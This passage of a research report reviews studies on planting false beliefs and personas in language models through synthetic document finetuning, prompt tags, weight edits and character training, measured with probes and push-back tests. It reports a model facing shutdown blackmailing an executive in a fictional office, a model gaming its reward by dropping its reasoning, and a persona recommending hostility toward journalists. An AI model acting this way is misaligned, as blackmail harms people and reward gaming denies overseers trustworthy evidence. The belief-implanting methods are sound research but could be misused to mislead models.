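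These probes may have registered the expected answer rather than belief, as on opposite day. Two other results support a difference between prompting and SDF. When the researchers told the models to scrutinise their beliefs, the probes' readings fell further for prompted claims than for SDF claims. The researchers also built a stricter probe for Llama 3.1 8B, using 20 implanted false claims, 20 true claims implanted in the same way, and 20 facts they had left alone. They trained it on 59 of these 60 items and tested it on the remaining one, to see whether any single direction separated implanted falsehoods from truths.

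This linear probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed only SDF claims about recent events, failing on all of those dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it. It couldn't distinguish these trained-in claims from things the model knew.

The probe seems to have partly detected how "normal" a statement sounded, because the synthetic documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. Including true implanted claims was meant to rule out such clues, but it may not have removed all of them, so the probe could flag a claim that the model doesn't reject.

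### Training a model to believe its prompt

Despite these experiments, a prompt may be able to produce a deep belief. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to treat whatever appeared inside a special tag in its prompt as something it knew.

Each training example put a false fact in the tag, followed by a document that assumed the fact was true. The model learned to predict the document but not the tag. Across thousands of facts, it could learn a general rule that text in the tag describes the world. The researchers then put facts in the tag that the model had never seen in training. If the tag said that cakes bake at 450°F, for example, the model was supposed to write a recipe using that temperature without mentioning the source.

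Their *belief rate* is the share of replies that act on the fact without citing the tag or the prompt, either in the reply or in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions about unseen facts, the rate for Qwen3 8B was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

The starting figure makes the untrained model look more resistant than it was. In a smaller experiment with a different set of facts, this model acted on the tagged fact in 30% of replies, but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. So it often failed the test because it cited the prompt. Someone who says "according to this memo, the Leeds office closes on Friday" may well believe the memo. Training could raise the measured belief rate by removing such citations, even if the model accepted no more facts than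 before.

Model size may also matter. In the newer and larger Qwen3.6 27B, training raised the share of replies that acted on the fact to about 0.9, but the share that did so without citing the prompt was no more than 0.2. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that this model was mostly following the tag.

How well a belief survives challenge is a better guide to its depth than whether the model keeps quiet about its source. In a push-back test, the user asked the model whether it was sure, then claimed to have checked authoritative references and found the opposite. On one set of 80 facts, the original Qwen3 8B still asserted the false fact in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the trained model. Models that had learned a single fact through SDF resisted better. So the tag did more than make the model willing to repeat the prompt, but it had less effect than training on each fact separately.

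### Reading the activations with a Jacobian lens

A model might learn to act on tagged facts while still registering that they are false. To look for this, Sutradhar and Roger used a *Jacobian lens*, a refinement of the logit lens. The logit lens treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer, but a middle layer may encode information differently. The Jacobian lens therefore first multiplies the activations h at layer l by a matrix J, which estimates how a small change at that layer would alter the final layer:

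word scores at layer l = U · norm(J_l h_l).

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step and U is the matrix that turns final activations into word scores. At each layer, the researchers counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count over layers 16 to 28 of Qwen3 8B, just after the model has read the tag.

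| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on one false fact | The fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept the tag | False | 0.013 |

The original model represents a false fact as false even when its answers agree with it. The model trained on the tag barely distinguishes false facts from true ones, and its reading is close to that of an SDF model on its own implanted belief.

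The low reading could mean that the model accepts the fact, or that training changed its activations in a way the lens can't detect. Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model and got nearly the same result, which makes a misreading less likely. Training may also have suppressed the model's reaction to falsehood in general. When the researchers put false statements in the system prompt without the tag, the reading was 1.74 for the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained models, so some of the drop doesn't depend on the tag.

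If a low reading means the model has accepted a fact, the model should be most likely to keep asserting the facts with the lowest readings when challenged. The model trained only on documents showed no such relationship (a correlation of 0.03), perhaps because nearly all its readings were close to zero. After a second stage of training, the correlation was in the expected direction (−0.37).

### Training against the measure of belief

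That second stage used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the tagged fact without ever naming the prompt as its source. This raised the belief rate further, to about the level of SDF on some tests, and the share of facts that survived push-back rose from 47% to 55%.

But the reward was almost the same as the main measure of belief. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing its contents any more than before. In one of their failed attempts, which used a higher learning rate, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning, which left it nowhere to cite the prompt. The lens and the push-back test are more informative at this stage because the reward didn't target them directly.

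The same problem would arise if a developer rewarded a chatbot for sounding convinced after an argument. The owner's model might then stop writing phrases like "as you pointed out" and present its approval of monitoring as its own opinion. It would sound more sincere, but the transcript would be worse evidence of whether it was sincere.

### Can a prompt produce a deep belief?

Slocum and colleagues showed that 20 carefully written system prompts didn't give Llama 3.3 70B beliefs that withstood challenge. Sutradhar and Roger showed that a fact can come entirely from the prompt and still pass many of the same tests, at least in a small model with the right training. How the model has learned to treat the text seems to matter more than whether the fact is stored in the weights.

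The weights still contributed, because ordinary models don't have this training. Chatbots constantly encounter claims from users and documents, and an assistant that believed them all would be useless. The owner's model may have learned to treat such text as somebody's assertion, which it can go along with or not.

A belief can be fairly deep and still last only as long as the text that produced it stays in the prompt. While the tag is there, a well-trained model may use 450°F as the baking temperature in its estimates and defend that figure when a user objects. When the tag is removed, the model goes back to 350°F.

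### When new weights change only the answer

Changing the weights doesn't guarantee a deep belief either. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found "surface compliance" in models with edited weights. They use the term more narrowly than this report does, to mean that an edited model writes the new answer to an open question but doesn't choose it when the old answer is also offered. For example, an edited model might write that cakes bake at 450°F, then pick 350°F when given both temperatures to choose from.

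The researchers used three editing methods to implant 1,000 answers in Llama 3 8B. They also gave the model short passages supporting its original answers to see whether the edits would persist.

| Editing method | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer | Chooses it after reading support for the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 33.7% | 14.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 5.9% |
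| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 15.9% |
| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 14.5% |

If both tests covered the same thousand facts, at least 30.6% of RLEdit's answers and 21.2% of UltraEdit's were surface compliance in this sense. AlphaEdit largely passed, but it disturbed unrelated knowledge more than the other two methods did, and the model's scores on general tests fell as the edits accumulated.

When the context included a passage supporting the old answer, AlphaEdit's success rate fell from 79.4% to 5.9%, below that of the unedited model. AlphaEdit also did poorly in Slocum and colleagues' tests of generality, although they used it for complicated stories rather than single answers. Choosing 450°F from a list is much easier than working out how hotter ovens would affect a bakery's budget.

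Gu and colleagues take a return to the old answer as a sign that the edit never changed the model's memory. But listing the old answer puts it back in the context, where it may act as a reminder. The result does show that the new answer depended on how the researchers asked. This kind of edit fails the "saying" criterion, which comes well before any test of action in the list of seven.

SDF can also fail to produce a belief, depending on how the model interprets the documents. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to each document saying that it was false and written to mislead the model. The notice weakened only egregious beliefs. But when they trained the model on chats that told it to pretend the claim was true, and later removed that instruction, the model didn't believe the claim. The training had changed the model's weights, but apparently only in how it would pretend.

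When SDF does work, it can change more than the intended belief. Sutradhar and Roger asked Qwen3 8B whether various invented minerals, rivers and companies were real. The original model gave them an average probability of 0.008 of being real. This rose to 0.343 when averaged over 25 models, each trained with SDF on a different false fact. Training on one false fact seems to have made the models more credulous about others.

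### Why information in context can generalise better

In some respects, models make better use of information in the prompt than of information they were trained on. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared training Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of facts with putting the same facts in its prompt, minus some repetitive material when the set was large. The facts were about fictional celebrities or used nonsense words, so that Gemini couldn't already know them.

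In one test, Gemini was trained on sentences that put a name before a description, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". When it then saw only the description, it almost never picked the right name from a list. It was nearly always right when the sentences were in its context instead. Context also worked better than training when the model had to reverse comparisons between nonsense creatures or combine two statements into a conclusion, though the gap was smaller in some tests. Context hardly helped with categories about which the model had learned only one fact.

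If the cake claim behaved the same way, a model trained on "professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F" might struggle to say what professional bakers bake at 450°F. A model with that sentence in its prompt could read the answer there.

SDF avoids this weakness because it doesn't rely on one sentence. A language model writes the documents with the whole background story in context, so it works out many of the consequences before training starts. Lampinen and colleagues improved fine-tuning in a similar way, by having a model draw inferences from the facts in context and adding those inferences to the training data. Fine-tuning then worked as well as context alone, and sometimes better.

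Slocum and colleagues similarly found that training on 40,000 paraphrases of the background story worked about as well as training on varied documents when they asked the model about the claim directly, but much less well when the model had to use the claim in other tasks. A model can learn to repeat the 450°F figure from paraphrases, but it seems to need examples of the claim's consequences to plan a bakery around it.

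Of the parts of belief depth, beliefs from the prompt therefore do best on generality and worst on robustness. Lampinen and colleagues didn't test robustness, because their facts contradicted nothing the model had already learned and nobody argued against those facts.

### From a block of facts to an argument about values

In these experiments, the model received each claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F, through a system prompt or a tag and had no chance to object. The owner's model opposed secret monitoring at first and gave way after several replies, so its context also contains its objections and its admission that it had been wrong. The objections might make the new stance easier to reverse, while the admission might make it harder.

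In their test most like a conversation, Slocum and colleagues filled the context with 20 earlier exchanges, eight of which agreed with the false claim. They report in one place that these exchanges strengthened the belief and in another that a single good system prompt worked better, though even that was less effective than SDF. The researchers wrote the assistant's replies themselves, and the assistant never changed its mind during the exchanges.

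Slocum and colleagues note that they did not test beliefs about what ought to be, so it is also uncertain how far their results apply to values. Their finding about plausibility may still be relevant. The probability that the original model gave to a false answer predicted how well SDF would implant it, explaining close to 60% of the variation on most measures. Plenty of employers think secret monitoring is acceptable, so that view may be easier to implant than inverse-cube gravity. But telling a model to answer "from first principles" is a doubtful test of a value, because first principles don't settle how much privacy matters.

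Sutradhar and Roger did one experiment with goals rather than facts. They placed a version of Qwen3.6 27B, trained to accept the tag, in a fictional office as an email assistant called Alex. An executive was about to shut Alex down, and emails in the inbox showed that the executive was having an affair. With no added goal, the model used the affair as blackmail in 11 of 60 runs. A system prompt telling it to put practical results ahead of ethical concerns raised this to 23 of 60. When the tag instead stated that goal as a fact about Alex, the model used blackmail in 14 of 60 runs, a difference from the no-goal rate that could be due to chance.

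The difference between the tag and the instruction could also be chance in samples this small. The result also comes from the larger model, which mostly followed the tag instead of absorbing its contents. But there is a simpler reason to expect the tag to work less well for goals than for facts. A model that accepts a sentence about baking temperatures has the intended belief, but one that accepts a sentence about what Alex wants has only learned something about Alex, unless it also takes itself to be Alex and acts on Alex's goals.

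## Does taking on a character change what a model treats as true?

A model playing Charles Darwin will write that light travels through a substance called the aether, as Victorian scientists believed. Modern physicists reject this, and the model also treats it as false when out of character. If the model comes to treat the aether as real while playing Darwin, then a conversation that moves a model into a new character could change its beliefs as well as its words. The owner's argument may have done this by moving the model into the character of an adviser who accepts secret monitoring.

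Sturgeon and colleagues tested this in June 2026 with 15 historical characters, including Marie Curie, Thucydides and Richard Nixon. They used two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B. Historical characters suit the experiment because it is fairly clear what they believed and which of their beliefs were wrong.

### Darwin's mistakes and other mistakes

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each of four kinds for every character.

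| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | *Era-believed*: the aether carries light | *Era-false*: the Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | *Era-true*: species evolve by natural selection | *Era-disbelieved*: the continents drift |

The main comparison is between era-believed and era-false claims. Both are false and cover similar topics, and they differ only in whether the character would accept them. Anything that changes how a model treats falsehoods in general should therefore affect both equally.

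The researchers scored each claim with a linear probe trained on ordinary true and false statements, and calculated

gap = (change in score for era-believed claims) − (change in score for era-false claims).

The scale is calibrated so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. A gap of 0.1 therefore means that the character's mistaken beliefs moved a tenth of the way from false to true, compared with falsehoods the character would reject.

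They also tested whether the model would defend a claim it had made when a user challenged it, for example with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the first model defended the claim.

### From a prompt to a trained character

Two of the four ways of producing a character did not change the model's weights. One put up to 32 harmless biographical questions and answers in the context without naming the person, as in the Hitler experiment. The other used a system prompt describing the character's identity, era, manner and limits of knowledge. A third, *persona fine-tuning*, trained the model on in-character answers to 300 questions and kept the system prompt.

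*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used the most intensive method. A person writes roughly ten first-person statements describing a character. A teacher model answers questions while following those statements, and a student model learns to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. The student then trains on 10,000 reflections it writes about its own character and 2,000 conversations it has with itself. In models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, Maiya and colleagues found that these characters withstood attempts to break them better than characters produced by system prompts or steering.

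For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues tested models in which training on bad medical advice had produced emergent misalignment. These models had no historical character, so the researchers used other false claims, such as denials of the Holocaust and praise for dictators.

| Method | Llama: defends false claims | Llama: shift towards true | Qwen: defends false claims | Qwen: shift towards true |
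|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographical facts in context | below 14% | no comparable figure | below 17% | 0.03 |
| System prompt | below 14% | no comparable figure | below 17% | 0.03 |
| Persona fine-tuning | 14% | −0.03 | 17% | 0.05 |
| Open Character Training | 62% | 0.20 | 42% | 0.09 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 0.28 | 43% | 0.15 |

After persona fine-tuning, Llama spoke as the character in 98.4% of replies, but the probe's output hardly changed and the model abandoned most of the character's mistakes when challenged. When asked whether it was sure about the aether, the fine-tuned Darwin withdrew the claim while staying in character, replying that it was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. This reply may also have been accurate role-play, because the prompt described Darwin as modest and willing to admit uncertainty.

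The challenge is also conversational pressure, so giving way doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claim. The fine-tuned Llama defended only 64.9% of era-true claims, but this was still far more than the 14.2% of era-believed claims it defended, and it defended almost no era-false ones (0.5%). Training had left the model slightly more likely to defend the character's mistakes than other falsehoods, but much less likely to defend them than truths.

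Open Character Training went further, especially in Llama. The trained Llama model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, and the probe's scores for era-disbelieved truths fell relative to era-true ones. None of the lighter methods had a clear effect of that kind. The size of Llama's shift depended heavily on the probe, however. It was 0.20 with a probe retrained on the new model, 0.04 with the original probe, and 0.39 when the researchers kept the original probe's direction but recalibrated its scale.

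### How deep is emergent misalignment?

The figures of 0.28 and 0.15 for emergent misalignment are averages over the two kinds of claim that shifted most, historical denial and praise for the perpetrators of atrocities. Llama's average shift over all 13 kinds the researchers tested was about 0.11. Because the historical characters faced different claims, the table can't show that emergent misalignment goes deeper than Open Character Training.

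Emergent misalignment goes deeper than ordinary persona training. The researchers trained Llama on 7,049 replies in the character of Ada Lovelace, using the same number of examples as the medical dataset and the same settings. Lovelace's mistaken beliefs moved 0.17 towards true, and the model defended 3.3% of them. The corresponding figures for the matching misaligned model were 0.44 and 45.8%. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona training leads a model to adopt a character it already contains, whereas emergent misalignment changes its view of the world.

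The results by subject are more relevant to values. In Llama, denials of historical facts moved 0.29 towards true and conspiracy theories 0.16, but endorsements of crime moved only 0.07 and endorsements of violence 0.03. What the model treats as true about history may have changed more than its moral attitudes. But the researchers fitted the probe to facts, so it may measure moral attitudes poorly.

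### Where a prompt alone falls

The prompt-only results are the closest to conversational pressure, because both depend entirely on the context. In Qwen, either kind of prompt moved the character's mistakes about 3% of the way from false to true. The shift was also inconsistent, since the system prompt produced a positive gap for only 9 of the 15 characters.

The researchers report Llama's prompt-only results on the probe's raw scale, which doesn't convert directly to the 0-to-1 scale. At the layer they used for the main comparison, the gap was 0.46 for biographical facts, 0.86 for the system prompt and 0.93 for persona fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model also had the system prompt in its context, so training added very little to the prompt's effect.

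At an earlier layer, Llama's system prompt lowered the scores of every kind of statement, including obvious truths. Era-false claims fell by 1.88, while era-believed claims, which are the character's mistakes, fell by 0.91. That difference alone produces a positive gap, so a positive gap doesn't mean that the era-believed claims had started to look true.

Only part of the gap comes from the character. At that earlier layer, 32 facts about the right person gave Llama a gap of 0.88, but a mixture of facts about the other characters gave 0.67, and encyclopedia facts about subjects such as Antarctica gave about 0.35. Without these controls, an experimenter would have attributed the effect to the character, when most of it came from reading about people or from reading any facts at all. In Qwen, only facts about the right person produced a positive gap. The researchers ran no similar control for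 the system prompt.

The system prompt also got Llama to take on the character more reliably than biographical facts did. With the system prompt, Llama always claimed to be the character, and its answers scored 59 out of 100 for fitting the character's worldview. With 32 biographical facts, it claimed the identity half the time and scored 30. It usually recognised famous people but never recognised some of the obscure ones, so the average for biographical facts includes many runs in which the model hadn't taken on any character.

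### What Darwin would say and what is true

To play Darwin well, a model has to track what Darwin would accept. Sturgeon and colleagues used their endorsement probe to separate, 95.2% of the time, false claims that were believed in the character's era from false claims that were not. The truth probe gave both kinds of claim similarly low scores, and its direction is nearly perpendicular to the endorsement probe's (a cosine of −0.003). Llama can therefore represent that a character would accept the aether without representing the aether as real.

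Removing the endorsement direction from the models' activations also provides a check on Open Character Training. This left 61% of the gap in Llama and 78% in Qwen. If training had only strengthened the models' representation of what the character would say, the gap should have disappeared. Most of the shift therefore seems to involve something other than endorsement, although other directions could also carry information about the character's opinions.

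Behaviour alone would give the wrong impression of these models. A prompted Llama that always claims to be Darwin treats that claim as true less strongly than its answers suggest. A model with Open Character Training defends its claims about as often as a misaligned model does, but the probe suggests a smaller internal change.

Relying on probes alone would also mislead an experimenter, because they would miss some of the model's behaviour. The misaligned Llama often defended false claims about neutral subjects, such as Paris being the capital of Germany, although the probe's scores for such claims had moved by only 0.01. A general tendency to stand by its statements can't fully explain this, because the same model defended ordinary truths only 35% of the time.

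The two measures agree somewhat. Among persona fine-tuned models, the chance of defending a claim rose from roughly 7% when the claim's probe score was one standard deviation below average to 27% when it was one standard deviation above. But the correlation was only 0.21, so the score is a poor predictor of whether a model will defend any one claim.

### When prompts go further

Other models take on characters from a prompt more thoroughly. After their experiments with biographical facts, Berczi and colleagues suggested that characters produced by context are usually role play and that fine-tuning makes them more real. But in the later *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues found that a two-sentence system prompt made GPT-4.1 play Voldemort or Stalin at least as persistently as fine-tuning did, even when a user asked it to step out of character.

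The system prompt also changed how GPT-4.1 behaved. When only biographical examples had suggested Voldemort, it refused to say how a leader could silence critical journalists. With the system prompt, it recommended turning the public against the journalists. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly resisted the same prompt, scoring 0.35 for depth of adoption on a scale from 0 to 1, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.96.

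Many characters changed a model's voice and little else. A GPT-4o persona with a mystical style refused all 40 harmful requests in the test. No combination of model, character and method produced a large change in value-laden behaviour without the model also adopting the identity. This is mildly reassuring about the owner's model, which still presents itself as an ordinary assistant. But every method in the study tried to produce a distinct identity, so the study couldn't have found an argument that changed one value without changing the identity.

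Just telling a model what it believes seems to have less effect. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* gave Qwen3 32B documents stating that Qwen3 holds a false belief, such as one about the chemistry of lipoic acid. When the documents were in its context, the model agreed that Qwen3 believed the claim but didn't assert the claim. After synthetic document finetuning (SDF) on such documents, it asserted the claim moderately often when the system prompt said it was Qwen3, and less often when the mistake could harm the user.

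The comparison favoured training, which used about 20 million tokens of documents, while the context held at most 30,000. The documents also explicitly said that the belief was false. Even so, a model can evidently accept a description of its own opinions without adopting those opinions.

### Training on first-person reactions

Beliefs about oneself may spread further than beliefs about the aether, because they bear on almost everything a person does. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, using ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They took six beliefs from the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. For each belief, they trained a separate copy of each model on about 343 short reactions to everyday events,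 such as a late bus. The reactions hardly ever named the belief.

The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians, with six replies to each situation, one for each belief. On types of question that weren't in training, such as how to cope or why something had happened, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't have this effect.

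Two predicted changes in behaviour appeared in all five sets of models that the researchers tested:

- Models trained on reactions from someone who felt worthless were less likely to state a need of their own than models trained on the opposite belief.
- Models trained on reactions from someone who felt incapable answered "I don't know" more often. On questions that they and their "capable" counterparts had both answered correctly when that option was missing, they were 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely to choose it.

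The "incapable" models were also more likely to stop after someone told them their answer was wrong. This effect was less specific to the belief, because the "worthless" Llama and Gemma models stopped nearly as often.

The researchers also used prompts to give untrained models the belief. Each prompt was a one-sentence statement, a persona description of 58 to 84 words, or that description followed by examples from the training data. The table averages the published effects for four models. Each figure is the difference in percentage points between a negative belief and its opposite.

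| Change in behaviour | Training | One sentence | Persona description | Persona and 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less likely to state a need | 12.5 | 11.8 | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| More likely to answer "I don't know" | 9.8 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 5.3 |
| More likely to stop after being told wrong | 11.4 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 12.0 |
| More likely to give up on hard problems | 13.6 | 30.2 | 23.9 | 18.4 |

By Wu and colleagues' count, prompting reproduced the effect of training in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and behaviour. In 12 of them, the best of these three prompts had at least as large an effect as training. Both failures were in Qwen3 8B. Training made it 15.8 points more likely to answer "I don't know", and no prompt added more than 2.2 points. Training also made it 9.2 points more likely to stop after being told it was wrong, and no prompt added more than 2.6 points.

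Wu and colleagues infer that the behaviour follows from the belief, however the model acquires it, but it could equally follow from role-playing. A model that reads "you are incapable" and then gives up on a hard problem is doing what the description implies, and the persona descriptions named some of the patterns that the questionnaire measured.

One analysis does separate training from prompting. It controlled for how closely each questionnaire reply resembled the typical replies for the belief. This removed almost all of the persona description's specific effect (the coefficient fell from 0.28 to 0.02), but the effect of training remained. Prompted models apparently chose replies that sounded like the description, whereas trained models favoured the belief more than this resemblance would explain. The analysis was exploratory and didn't cover the behavioural tasks.

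Even the trained belief was rather crude. When the researchers subtracted the score each reply received after the neutral request "Say something", the shift on the questionnaire in Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 22 points to 6. Much of the training's effect was therefore to make the model more likely to produce certain sentences whatever the situation. When the researchers replaced the training prompt with an assistant prompt, or removed it, between 44% and 88% of the shift remained.

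### A character reached by argument

A prompt can change a model's behavior as much as training does while barely changing a truth probe's output. If the owner's argument worked like a prompted character, the model could draft a permissive handbook, explain it fluently and still drop the view after one expression of doubt.

The argument could have a deeper effect than these prompts because the owner gave reasons and nobody told the model to play an adviser who accepts monitoring. The question of monitoring also has no settled answer, unlike the question of whether the aether exists, so the model's original view may be easier to displace.

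The model also wrote the concession itself. In training, first-person reactions had a larger effect when the model produced them as its own replies than when the text attributed the same sentences to someone called Sam (22.0 points versus 16.5 in Llama 3.1 8B). If text in the context works the same way as training text, the model's admission that it had given privacy too much weight could matter more than anything the owner wrote. But mixing in reactions from a competing belief made the trained belief less specific than mixing in neutral ones did, and the owner's model objected for several replies before it conceded, so its replies are mixed too. Wu and colleagues didn't test long conversations or contrary evidence.

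An experimenter could adapt the comparison between Darwin's mistakes and other mistakes by using two sets of claims about monitoring that the model rejects in a fresh chat. The persuaded adviser would accept one set, such as "a firm may secretly read messages to catch a thief", and still reject the other, such as "a firm may secretly read messages to find out who is pregnant". If the scores of both sets rose equally after the argument, either the model would have become more permissive about monitoring in general or the long conversation would have shifted the probe. If only the first set's scores rose, that would show that the argument had a specific effect. The experimenter would then need a probe for what the adviser would say, to check how much of the rise remained after removing that probe's direction.

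A one-sentence prompt would be a useful baseline for judging the model's conduct. In a fresh chat, the experimenter could tell the model, "You consider secret monitoring acceptable when a firm suspects theft," then ask it to write the handbook. If this handbook were as permissive as the one written after the argument, the earlier handbook would not be evidence that the owner's reasons had influenced the model more than a one-line character description would.
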